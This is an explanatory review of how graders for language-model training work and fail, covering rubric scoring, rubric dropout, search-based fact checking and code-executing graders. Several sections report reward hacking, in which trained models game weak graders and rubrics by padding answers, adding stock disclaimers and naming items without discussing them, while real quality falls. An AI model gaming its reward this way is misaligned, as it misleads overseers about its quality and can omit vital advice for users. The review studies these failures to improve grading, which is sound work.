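A developer with a weak grader can't tell from the grader's scores when real improvement has ended. In all four runs, the training grader's score peaked at or just before the last check. Having a panel grade the model at every check would show when improvement stopped, but it is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the trained model's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap.

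They put the rubric in the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they calculated how likely the model was to write those same answers with the rubric in its prompt and with only the question. The measure is the average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of a word:

gap = (log-probability without the rubric) − (log-probability with the rubric)

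If the two values are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the model, given only the question, writes more as it would if it were also given the rubric. Writing that way is a good target by the panel's standards, because even the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions when given the rubric and 0.25 without it.

The gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak graders, the gap stopped closing midway through training. In the medical runs with three sizes of model, stopping at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score. Stopping at the training grader's own peak would have lost 0.45% to 1.81%, so the gap gave a slightly better stopping point. The gap measures only how closely the model follows the rubric, so it can't reveal omissions.

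### Rubric dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of each one at every training step, always keeping at least three criteria. All outputs for the same question got the same shortened rubric, so their scores remained comparable. Evaluation always used the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls to the grader.

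Dropout, which leaves out some of the rubric's criteria at random, doesn't change the relative size of outputs' average leads. Suppose output A beats the rest on one criterion worth 6 points, and output B beats them on six criteria worth 1 point each. With half the criteria left out, both have an average lead of 3 points, but A's lead is either 6 or 0 each time, while B's is usually between 2 and 4. The reward therefore varies more for an output that relies on a single criterion, as a shortcut often does. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

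They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade the models' answers to separate questions. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest model's answers in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. The table shows Claude's scores averaged over steps 400 to 600, by the share of criteria left out.

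| Model size | Medicine, none | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, none | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the largest model, leaving out half of the criteria also reduced false credits, from 40.4% to 37.2% of criteria in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. Leaving out 60% lowered the medical score to 27.7%, slightly below the score with all criteria included, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

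The gain in medicine is uncertain because nearly every figure comes from a single run. Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated one setting, the 4-billion-parameter model with half of the medical criteria left out. The first run scored 26.2% and the second 23.1%, which is no better than keeping all the criteria. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model are more convincing, though they too come from single runs.

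Dropout mainly slowed the later decline. In science, the largest model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half of the criteria were left out, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping training at the peak would have worked much better, since the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%. But finding the peak requires a stronger grader or a reliable stopping signal.

The researchers also tried leaving out similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-duplicate couldn't keep rewarding the same shortcut. This method scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons. The consistency is encouraging, but each gain is smaller than the difference between the two repeated runs.

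### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the model they had trained with the strong medical grader against the original model. They showed the panel both models' answers to 500 questions side by side. The three graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

The graders without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. The last column shows the change when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

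| Quality | Original | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained model covered more, but its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include, but they can hardly list every way it might mislead or ramble.

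The trained model met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding something, 49.6%, down from 51.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, which are easy to add to any medical answer. The rate for specific factual statements, which carry about half the total weight, rose from 21.1% to 33.7%. Those statements usually require knowledge, so the trained model did more than add padding.

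A stronger training grader reduced this problem but didn't remove it. In medicine, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and by 0.31 with the strong one.

### How far can the panel be trusted?

Because the panel can be wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues also compared graders with human experts on about 3,200 criteria in each domain. In medicine, the panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79.7 to 80.9, compared with 80.2 for the strong training grader and 76.3 for the weak one. The strong grader was therefore about as good as the panel members, so the 15% to 21% of its new credits that the panel rejected may partly reflect ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. That would also explain why the rejection rate didn't rise. Ordinary disagreement explains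 the weak grader's results less well, because the scores it gave kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off.

The graders without a rubric were not neutral either. Their prompt required them to rate an answer that lists many things and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one, and to base the rating for factual correctness on the number of false claims, not their proportion. An answer nearly three times as long would therefore get a lower rating even if the same proportion of its claims were wrong. As the model met more of the criteria for including something, it made more false claims, but the proportion hardly changed. The lower correctness rating therefore probably reflects the greater length more than a loss of medical knowledge, though a patient who acts on one of the extra false claims is still worse off.

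On HealthBench questions the effect was much weaker, and graders without a rubric preferred the original in only 57% of the cases with a clear winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding faults. But these graders didn't see the rubrics, and the model hadn't trained on them, so the rubrics can't explain the smaller drop in ratings. A more likely reason is that the answers grew less in length, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

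### Omissions or adding up?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal with other models and offers a different explanation. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of criteria, agreed by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria include whether an answer states clearly that someone needs emergency care. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria that applied.

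The paper attributes the loss to the weighted sum, which lets points for easy criteria make up for missing a vital one. To test this, the researchers kept every criterion word for word but grouped them, so that a group earned points only if the output met all of its criteria. The score on the physicians' criteria was 34.9 instead of 26.0, which recovers about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% brought the score to only 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

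Omissions from rubrics matter too. Adding one criterion to the ordinary rubrics raised the score to 34.2. It required that the answer address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Combining that criterion with rewritten, grouped rubrics gave 43.1, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

The researchers also showed the incentive directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and regrading them with the ordinary rubrics. The rewards are on a scale of 100.

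| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Add a needless, risky medical test | +0.3 |
| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |

Removing the key advice changed the reward no more than harmless rewording did. A model that left out this advice and named one more item would get a higher reward.

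These results depend on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which graded the outputs. It agreed with physicians slightly less than they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65). A second grader, from the same family as the grader used in training, also found a drop on the physicians' criteria, but of 8 points instead of 28, so the drop itself is more certain than its size.

The reversal doesn't occur in every field. The next table shows how often two graders without a rubric preferred the original model, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts.

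| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Both graders chose the original model in medicine and the trained model in writing. In science, DeepSeek gave the trained model credit for its fuller answers despite their length, but GPT-5.6-luna did not. Whether rubric training has improved a model can therefore depend on how much weight a grader gives to completeness.

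### Finding the gaps in a rubric

Developers can look for omissions in a rubric before training starts. In *RubricArmor*, one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms that the answer is flawed, and a third revises the rubric to catch the flaw. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In a test on pairs of outputs, the resulting rubrics gave the better output the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt.

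Some faults appear only once training has changed the model's outputs. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore adds criteria during training by comparing outputs. Models trained this way did better on tests of instruction following and reasoning than models trained on a fixed set of human-written criteria.

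## Does letting the grader search for evidence help?

A grader with a search engine can check any factual statement in an output, including one that no reference or rubric covers. Search usually makes factual grading more accurate, but the grader still has to find the right pages and read them correctly.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Many search-based graders follow SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024. They designed it for long answers, where a grader can miss one wrong date among dozens of correct statements. A language model does everything except the search.

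Suppose an output about the Leaning Tower of Pisa reads: "Construction began in 1173. It has nine storeys, including the bell chamber."

1. The model splits the output into single claims, here one about the date and one about the storeys.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It has nine storeys" becomes "The Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys, including the bell chamber."
3. It drops claims that have nothing to do with the question.
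4. It writes a search query for each remaining claim, such as "Leaning Tower of Pisa number of storeys", reads the results and searches again if necessary.
5. It decides whether the results support the claim. They confirm 1173 but give eight storeys, so the output has one supported claim out of two.

Where the grader searches may not matter much for well-documented topics. *FactAlign* (2024) repeated SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia instead of Google, and its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

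A grader can catch the error about the storeys without knowing anything about the tower, but every step except the search depends on the grader's ability. Splitting the answer into claims is the easiest of these steps. Researchers checked how a model had split 120 passages for *VetScore* (2026), a fact checker for veterinary answers. They found faults in 11, mostly minor, and correcting them hardly changed the scores. A compound claim that the model fails to split can do more harm. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that models credited such claims when the evidence supported only part of them, much as rubric graders do with compound criteria. A page that confirms the date 1173 could then earn credit for the nine storeys as well.

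Splitting a claim also helps only if the grader judges the parts well. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B on rumours from breaking news. The model's F1 score was 0.56 when it judged each rumour whole, and 0.63 when it received the rumour in parts, each with a correct verdict and evidence that people had picked out for it. With the same evidence but no verdicts, the score was 0.55. On another collection, where the model received the parts but only the evidence for the whole claim, splitting lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69.

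The grader must also decide what to check and how much each error matters. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating every statement as checkable can unfairly penalise an output for its examples and hypothetical cases. A wrong number of storeys matters little if the question was about the tower's architectural style.

### A grader that chooses its tools

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested search and code execution in pairwise grading. The team, from Apple and the University of Cambridge, built a system that first has a language model answer questions about each output, such as whether running code would help to check it. The answers determine which of three tools the system uses:

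- The fact checker follows SAFE but skips the relevance step. By default it makes up to three searches per claim.
- The code checker passes the output to OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write tests, run them and draw a conclusion.
- The mathematics checker uses the same interpreter, with instructions to check calculations.

The grader then reads both outputs together with the tools' findings and picks the better one. If no tool seems useful, the system falls back on an ordinary grader without tools. If a tool seems useful for only one of the two outputs, the system chooses at random between using it and falling back on the ordinary grader.

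Existing tests had become too easy, so the researchers built three harder sets of answer pairs. For the first, GPT-4o-mini wrote two long factual answers to each of 100 questions, and the researchers planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one answer from each pair. The second set paired correct solutions to 310 competition programming problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. The third paired GPT-4o's wrong answers to 116 school mathematics problems with the correct answers. The researchers also used RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 mathematics problems.

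The table shows how often graders picked the right output, where guessing would give 50%. The simple prompt asks for the better output, and the detailed prompt also tells the grader to write its own answer first.

| Task | Grader | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63 | 81 |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78 | 80 |
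| Programming | GPT-3.5, simple prompt | 31 | 71 |
| Programming | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38 | 72 |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75 | 93 |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88 | 93 |

On long factual answers, a more detailed prompt achieved most of the improvement that search did. The 81% and 80% are nearly the same measurement, because Findeis and colleagues reused the same tool-based verdicts in both rows and changed only the fallback grader, which this task hardly needed. So one search-based system scored about 80%, and the detailed prompt came within two or three pairs of it at a much lower cost. Search helped simpler graders most, including GPT-3.5. When non-expert human annotators didn't call a tie, they picked the right answer 77% of the time, slightly less often than the GPT-4-class graders with search. But the errors in this test were planted names and dates,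 which are the easiest kind for a search to catch.

Without tools, every grader did worse than chance on the programming problems, choosing the correct solution 26% to 42% of the time. The researchers suggest that the graders favoured the style of GPT-4's failed solutions. With code execution, GPT-3.5, a weak grader, almost caught up with GPT-4o. However, the interpreter wrote the tests and drew the conclusions, so part of the judgement came from the tool.

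In mathematics, tools clearly helped on RewardMATH. But on the 116 harder problems, graders with tools reached only about 56%, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt did better without tools.

Tools made grading worse on some easy tasks. On simple programming problems, where GPT-4-class graders already scored above 97%, accuracy fell by up to 9 points, perhaps because running the code introduced new errors. On general conversation and safety questions, the system used no tool for 74% of the pairs, and accuracy fell by at most about 2 points.

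Findeis and colleagues read 30 of the pairs in this last group where the system had used a tool and still chosen wrongly. In 9, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For example, it fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one when it should have chosen the refusal. In 18, including some of those 9, the grader was wrong both with and without tools.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o a search engine and a code interpreter without the rest of their system. Accuracy didn't noticeably improve on any of the four sets tested, and the model often failed to give its verdict in the required format. Newer models have had much more training in using tools, so they probably need less guidance.

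### When to search and when to decline

Searching for evidence on every output takes a lot of resources. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) therefore have the grader search only when it is uncertain, and decline to give a verdict if it is still too uncertain after searching.

The grader first judges the answer from its own knowledge. If p is the probability it gives to the verdict "True", its uncertainty is:

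U = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The uncertainty U is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.06 when p is 0.99. If U is below a first threshold, the system accepts the grader's verdict. Otherwise it searches the web with the original question, adds the top three results to the prompt and has the grader judge again. If the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, the system accepts the second verdict. If not, it leaves the case for a person.

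The thresholds come from a calibration set of 1,000 answers whose correct verdicts are known. The developer chooses a limit on the error rate, say 20%, and the system looks for the two thresholds that accept the most verdicts while staying within it. To allow for luck, the system checks an upper estimate of the error rate against the limit. If 80 of 500 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed rate is 16% and the upper estimate is about 19%, which is within the limit. If 8 of 50 are wrong, the observed rate is still 16%, but the upper estimate is about 27%, so the system rejects those thresholds.

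The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the error rate among accepted verdicts is within the limit. It applies to the accepted verdicts as a group and not to any single one. It also assumes that:

- new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions
- the grader, the model it grades and the task stay the same
- search results don't become less reliable
- the developer fixed the thresholds in advance

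The researchers mainly used the method in a way that breaks the last assumption, because they tried many pairs of thresholds on the calibration data and kept the best. Strictly correcting for this can greatly reduce the share of verdicts accepted. With a 20% limit on the error rate and Qwen3-8B as both grader and answering model, the share fell from 82% to 5% on one set of questions and from 74% to 30% on another. Without the correction, average error rates on new questions still stayed within the limit in every combination of models and questions tested.

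The table shows results for Qwen3-8B as the grader on 2,000 questions from each set. The last two columns give the share of verdicts accepted with a 20% limit, first without search and then with it.

| Answers written by | Questions | Accuracy, no search (%) | Accuracy, search (%) | Accepted, no search (%) | Accepted, search allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 71 | 84 | 59 | 100 |
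| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Open | 54 | 79 | 7 | 82 |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 44 | 88 | 3 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 58 | 76 | 5 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | TriviaQA | 78 | 81 | 82 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | NQ-Open | 63 | 71 | 22 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | PopQA | 61 | 77 | 8 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | HotpotQA | 65 | 69 | 27 | 47 |

Search improved accuracy in every row. In one case, a larger Qwen grader accepted an answer that named Steve Carell as the voice of a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, calling it "a well-documented fact", then rejected it after the search results named Johnny Depp. But search helped less when the grader judged answers from the much larger Llama model, which is where a weak grader most needs help. It added 3 to 16 points there, compared with 13 to 44 points when the grader judged answers from a model of its own size.

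Part of the increase in accepted verdicts came from the prompt. On HotpotQA, the system accepted 5% of verdicts with the ordinary prompt, 57% with the search prompt but no search results, and 74% with the search prompt and real results. The search prompt includes an instruction to base the verdict on the results, so leaving them out may have made the grader reject more answers, and many of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong. Asking the grader to reconsider its first verdict, without the search prompt, brought the accepted share to only 7%.

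A 20% error rate is too high for many uses. With a 5% limit, the system accepted 12% of Qwen3-8B's verdicts on its own TriviaQA answers and almost none on the other three sets. The verdicts treated as correct came from a small model that compared each answer with a reference, so its mistakes affect both the calibration and the reported error rates. The method saves human work on new questions, but someone must first supply reference answers for the calibration set.

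### Missing pages and true claims without support

A search can fail because the right page isn't there. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model checked 293 claims twice. It first searched small collections of evidence that human annotators had selected, then searched either all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages.

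On 100 real-world claims, accuracy fell from 65% with the selected evidence to 36% with the archive. For most of these claims, the archive lacked at least one of the pages the annotators had cited. The selected evidence was also easier to use, because it was the annotators' own short answers.

Accuracy on the two sets of Wikipedia claims fell by 19 and 17 points, for a different reason. The model did about as well as before on claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. But of the 65 claims they had marked "not enough information", it got 49 right with the small collections and only 14 with all of Wikipedia. With all of Wikipedia, it found pages on the subject and judged 48 of the 65 claims to be supported or refuted. Some of those verdicts may be right, since the annotators could have missed evidence, but related pages can also make a grader too confident.

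A version of the grader that chose its own searches made 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of about one, but wasn't clearly more accurate.

A true claim may have no page to support it, for instance because it concerns an obscure person or a recent discovery. SAFE would mark it "not supported", the same verdict a false claim gets. Badshah and colleagues also saw graders reject answers because the search results didn't contain the exact wording. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to avoid true but poorly documented statements. A separate verdict for missing evidence would help if the grader used it only when evidence was missing.

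### Outdated pages and sources that disagree

Searches can return pages that are out of date. One of Badshah and colleagues' questions asks which North African country has a plain green flag, and the reference answer is Libya. The search results supported this answer with a page about the flag Libya used under Gaddafi and replaced in 2011. A grader that relied on that page would accept an outdated answer.

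The web as a whole may change less than its individual pages. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches three months later, on average, fewer than half of the pages were the same, but error rates stayed within the limits they had set.

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is about models that answer questions, but a grader that searches has to deal with the same pages. The researchers found that the best models failed mainly after retrieving the right evidence, because other pages misled them. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of pages for 144 questions about changing facts.

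| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8 |
| Outdated pages added | 64.6 |
| Outdated pages and pages on similar questions added | 55.6 |
| The same, plus old news with new dates and invented facts | 43.1 |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 |

Outdated pages alone did limited damage, since the model could usually pick the newest page. The model relied heavily on dates and web addresses. When the researchers swapped the addresses of correct and false pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by almost 24 points. A false page with a recent date on a respectable-looking site is therefore a serious danger.

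For laws and technical standards, a grader could check a register of what is in force instead of guessing. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses such a register as a benchmark for graders, because a simple lookup flags every clause the register marks as replaced. The lookup's accuracy depends on the register's, so the test also includes versions of the register with up to half of the links missing.

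A grader that knows nothing about a subject has to rely almost entirely on what the sources report. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested graders on news claims about invented people. The graders accepted almost none of the claims without a report, and when given reports they accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rate.

Sometimes reliable sources disagree, and the right verdict is that the evidence conflicts. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models 150 claims that annotators had labelled as having conflicting evidence, along with that evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence included a general refutation and an exception for lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods. The prompt explained the "conflicting" verdict in detail and gave three examples, but the models still chose "supported" or "refuted" for 21% to 48% of the claims.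 When Xu asked separately whether the evidence was mixed, two of the models answered yes for about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong this way, so these two could often recognise the conflict but didn't use it in their verdicts. Nobody has independently checked the annotators' labels, so some of the models' verdicts may be defensible.

### Evidence that the grader misreads or overrides

A grader can also have the right passage and still give the wrong verdict. With the small collections, Pavlíček and colleagues' system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled, and for 33 of them the model had all the evidence in its prompt. The model itself gave no definite verdict in 15 of those 33 cases. In the other 18 it gave one, but the system's safety rules overturned it.

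One of those claims was that Labor Day can't honour workers' contributions. The model found a sentence that showed the opposite and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because this contradicted its reasoning, a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Ten models showed similar problems and gave no definite verdict on 8% to 38% of the claims that had a definite label. Rules meant to prevent unsupported verdicts can therefore remove correct ones too.

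Graders may reject evidence that contradicts what they believe, as Lee and colleagues found with reference answers. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) first asked seven models to judge each claim several times without evidence. When a model had given the same wrong verdict every time, accurate evidence corrected it in only 25% to 44% of cases. Models that had been right every time kept their verdict despite false evidence in 30% to 72% of cases.

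Telling graders to trust the evidence more would lead them to correct more of their confident errors but keep fewer of their confident correct verdicts. A good grader has to tell reliable evidence from unreliable, and the models differed widely in this. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 41% of its confident errors and kept 72% of its confident correct verdicts. The much smaller Llama 3 8B corrected 31% and kept 30%, so false evidence changed its verdict far more often than true evidence did.

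## What can running code settle, and what do tests miss?

Running code gives a grader the result of a calculation or test, rather than the statements by other people that a search returns. That result can make up for much of a grader's missing ability. For example, code execution brought GPT-3.5 almost level with GPT-4o on Findeis and colleagues' programming problems. But the result covers only what somebody wrote the code to calculate or test.

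### How a grader uses code

A grader with a code interpreter works in a loop. It reasons about what to check, writes a short program, and reads the output. Then it either writes another program or gives its verdict.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a grader had to choose between two outputs, A and B. The task was to write a letter in English to a friend who had moved away, entirely in capitals and with the letter O appearing at least 40 times.

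1. It decided to check the capitals and count the Os.
2. It wrote a few lines of Python that compared each output with a copy converted to capitals and counted the Os in each.
3. The interpreter reported 58 Os for A, all in capitals, and 60 Os for B, not all in capitals.
4. The grader chose A.

Qwen3-8B, the model the researchers trained to create this grader, made the same comparison without code. It counted 23 Os in A and 20 in B, judged that both had failed, and then chose B because it supposedly contained more Os.

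The program settled two of the requirements. The grader still had to read the text to judge whether it was in English and whether it was a letter to a friend. The program also counted only capital Os, so it could have undercounted in a text that broke the rule about capitals. That made no difference here, but it shows that a grader can make mistakes in its code as well as in its reasoning.

### Training a grader to run code

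Xu and colleagues, from Google and Emory University, trained a grader called TIR-Judge on about 26,000 examples in mathematics, programming, general reasoning, instruction following, helpfulness and safety. In some examples, people had labelled the better output. For others, the researchers had several models answer problems and used known answers or a program to find the correct outputs. The grader learned to score single outputs, compare two, and pick the best of several.

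The reward for each attempt at grading was:

reward = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × T)

C is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the grader kept to the required format, ran code at most three times, and wrote code without errors, and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict therefore earns 1 after three error-free runs but only 0.1 after four, and a wrong verdict earns 0. For questions about safety and general helpfulness, T was 1 only if the grader ran no code, which discouraged pointless programs.

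One version of TIR-Judge started by imitating about 10,000 successful gradings by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned from its own successful attempts without a teacher model. The two did about equally well, and training TIR-Judge-Zero cost roughly $690 in computing time.

The table shows how often three graders picked the better of two outputs on six tests. All three use the same eight-billion-parameter model.

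| Test | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B with code (%) | TIR-Judge-Zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| IFBench | 61.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 |
| RewardBench | 87.0 | 86.2 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 77.9 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| JudgeBench | 67.5 | 65.9 | 72.0 |

On a seventh test, RewardBench 2, the grader had to pick the best of several outputs. TIR-Judge-Zero scored 73.4%, close to the 76.5% scored by Claude Opus 4, the top model on the test at the time. It did better than Opus on mathematics (84.1% against 74.9%) but much worse on factual accuracy (64.8% against 82.7%), where a code interpreter cannot help.

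### Does the improvement come from the code or from the training?

Giving the untrained model an interpreter lowered its accuracy on five of the six tests and barely changed it on the sixth. When it scored outputs one at a time on IFBench, its accuracy dropped from 55.9% to 27.1%. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3 points on RewardBench with code, though it gained 3 on PPE Correctness. It sometimes ran so many programs that it reached the limit without giving a verdict.

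The last column of the table combines the effects of code and training. To separate them, Xu and colleagues trained another grader on the same data with the interpreter switched off. The grader with code was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, but slightly less accurate on chat and safety. So running code itself helps, but these small models needed training before they could benefit from it. Newer models, which get far more practice with tools during training, may not need special training in grading.

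The separate parts of PPE Correctness show where the improvement occurred.

| Part | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B with code (%) | TIR-Judge-Zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 |
| Mixed academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8 | 72.0 | 76.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 |

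The trained grader gained 11 to 22 points on the first three parts, where a program can count, calculate or run the output. It gained only 1 to 3 points on the last two, which depend more on knowledge.

Xu and colleagues also had TIR-Judge-Zero choose among 16 answers to each of 30 competition problems from 2025. Qwen 2.5 32B, which wrote the answers, solved 3 problems in a single attempt and 4 by majority vote. The grader chose a correct answer on 14. It is a quarter of the size of Qwen 2.5 32B, but it is newer and may well be better at math, so it may not be the weaker model. When a much stronger model, a reasoning version of Qwen3-32B, wrote the answers, the grader chose correctly on 24 problems, the same number as majority vote.

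### Handing over the arithmetic

Small graders can have trouble even with plain calculation. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked Llama models with one and three billion parameters to check calculations with several three-digit numbers. The smaller model's accuracy fell sharply as the calculations grew longer, while the larger model's stayed steady. Letting the smaller model write and run code prevented most of the drop.

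Their method, T1, applies this to mathematics problems. A small model writes 64 solutions to a problem. For each solution, the same model turns the reasoning into a program, runs it and compares the result with what the solution claims. T1 discards the solutions that fail this check. A second grader, usually also a small model, scores the rest. T1 then adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The small models learned both grading steps from examples supplied by larger models.

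On 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, the one-billion-parameter Llama with T1 did better than the eight-billion-parameter Llama answering once. A one-billion-parameter grader with the code check was also better at choosing answers than an eight-billion-parameter grader without it. The code made the grader's output only about 14% longer.

The check helped most in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability. It made the results worse in geometry, perhaps because a solution's calculations can be correct even when they are based on a wrong idea of the figure. It also helped on problems of medium difficulty but lowered the score on the hardest ones.

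T1 can't rescue a right solution that the code check has wrongly rejected. Kang and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that rejecting more wrong solutions always improves the final choice, but their proof holds the treatment of right solutions fixed. With two attempts, each as likely to be right as wrong, and a coin toss whenever the grader gives both the same score, the chance of ending up with a right one is:

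(1 + p + q) / 4

Here p is the share of wrong solutions that the grader rejects, and q is the share of right ones that it accepts. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 while q stays at 0.8 raises the chance from 60% to 65%. If the stricter check also lowers q to 0.6, the chance falls back to 60%. A code check is worth adding only if it raises p by more than it lowers q, as it apparently did on the easier problems.

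### Grading actions with a model, with code, or with both

Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks by operating software. A grader has to find out whether the agent did the task, and the agent's own report isn't reliable evidence. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a system for studying and training such agents. GPT-5 wrote 1,000 simulated applications for it, such as shops and booking services, each with a database and ten tasks. For each task, GPT-5 also wrote a program that compares the database before and after the agent's work.

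The researchers compared three ways of grading. In the first, GPT-5 read the record of the agent's actions. In the second, the program alone graded the agent, based on the changes in the database and the agent's final answer. In the third, GPT-5 read both the record and the program's findings. They trained agents of three sizes with each method and tested them on three outside benchmarks, so the scores below measure how useful each method was for training, not how often its verdicts were right.

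| Agent | Grading in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | No training | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| 4 billion | Model | 51.9 | 15.7 | 6.7 |
| 4 billion | Code | 55.7 | 14.9 | 6.2 |
| 4 billion | Both | 64.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
| 8 billion | No training | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| 8 billion | Model | 55.5 | 26.4 | 10.6 |
| 8 billion | Code | 60.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| 8 billion | Both | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
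| 14 billion | No training | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
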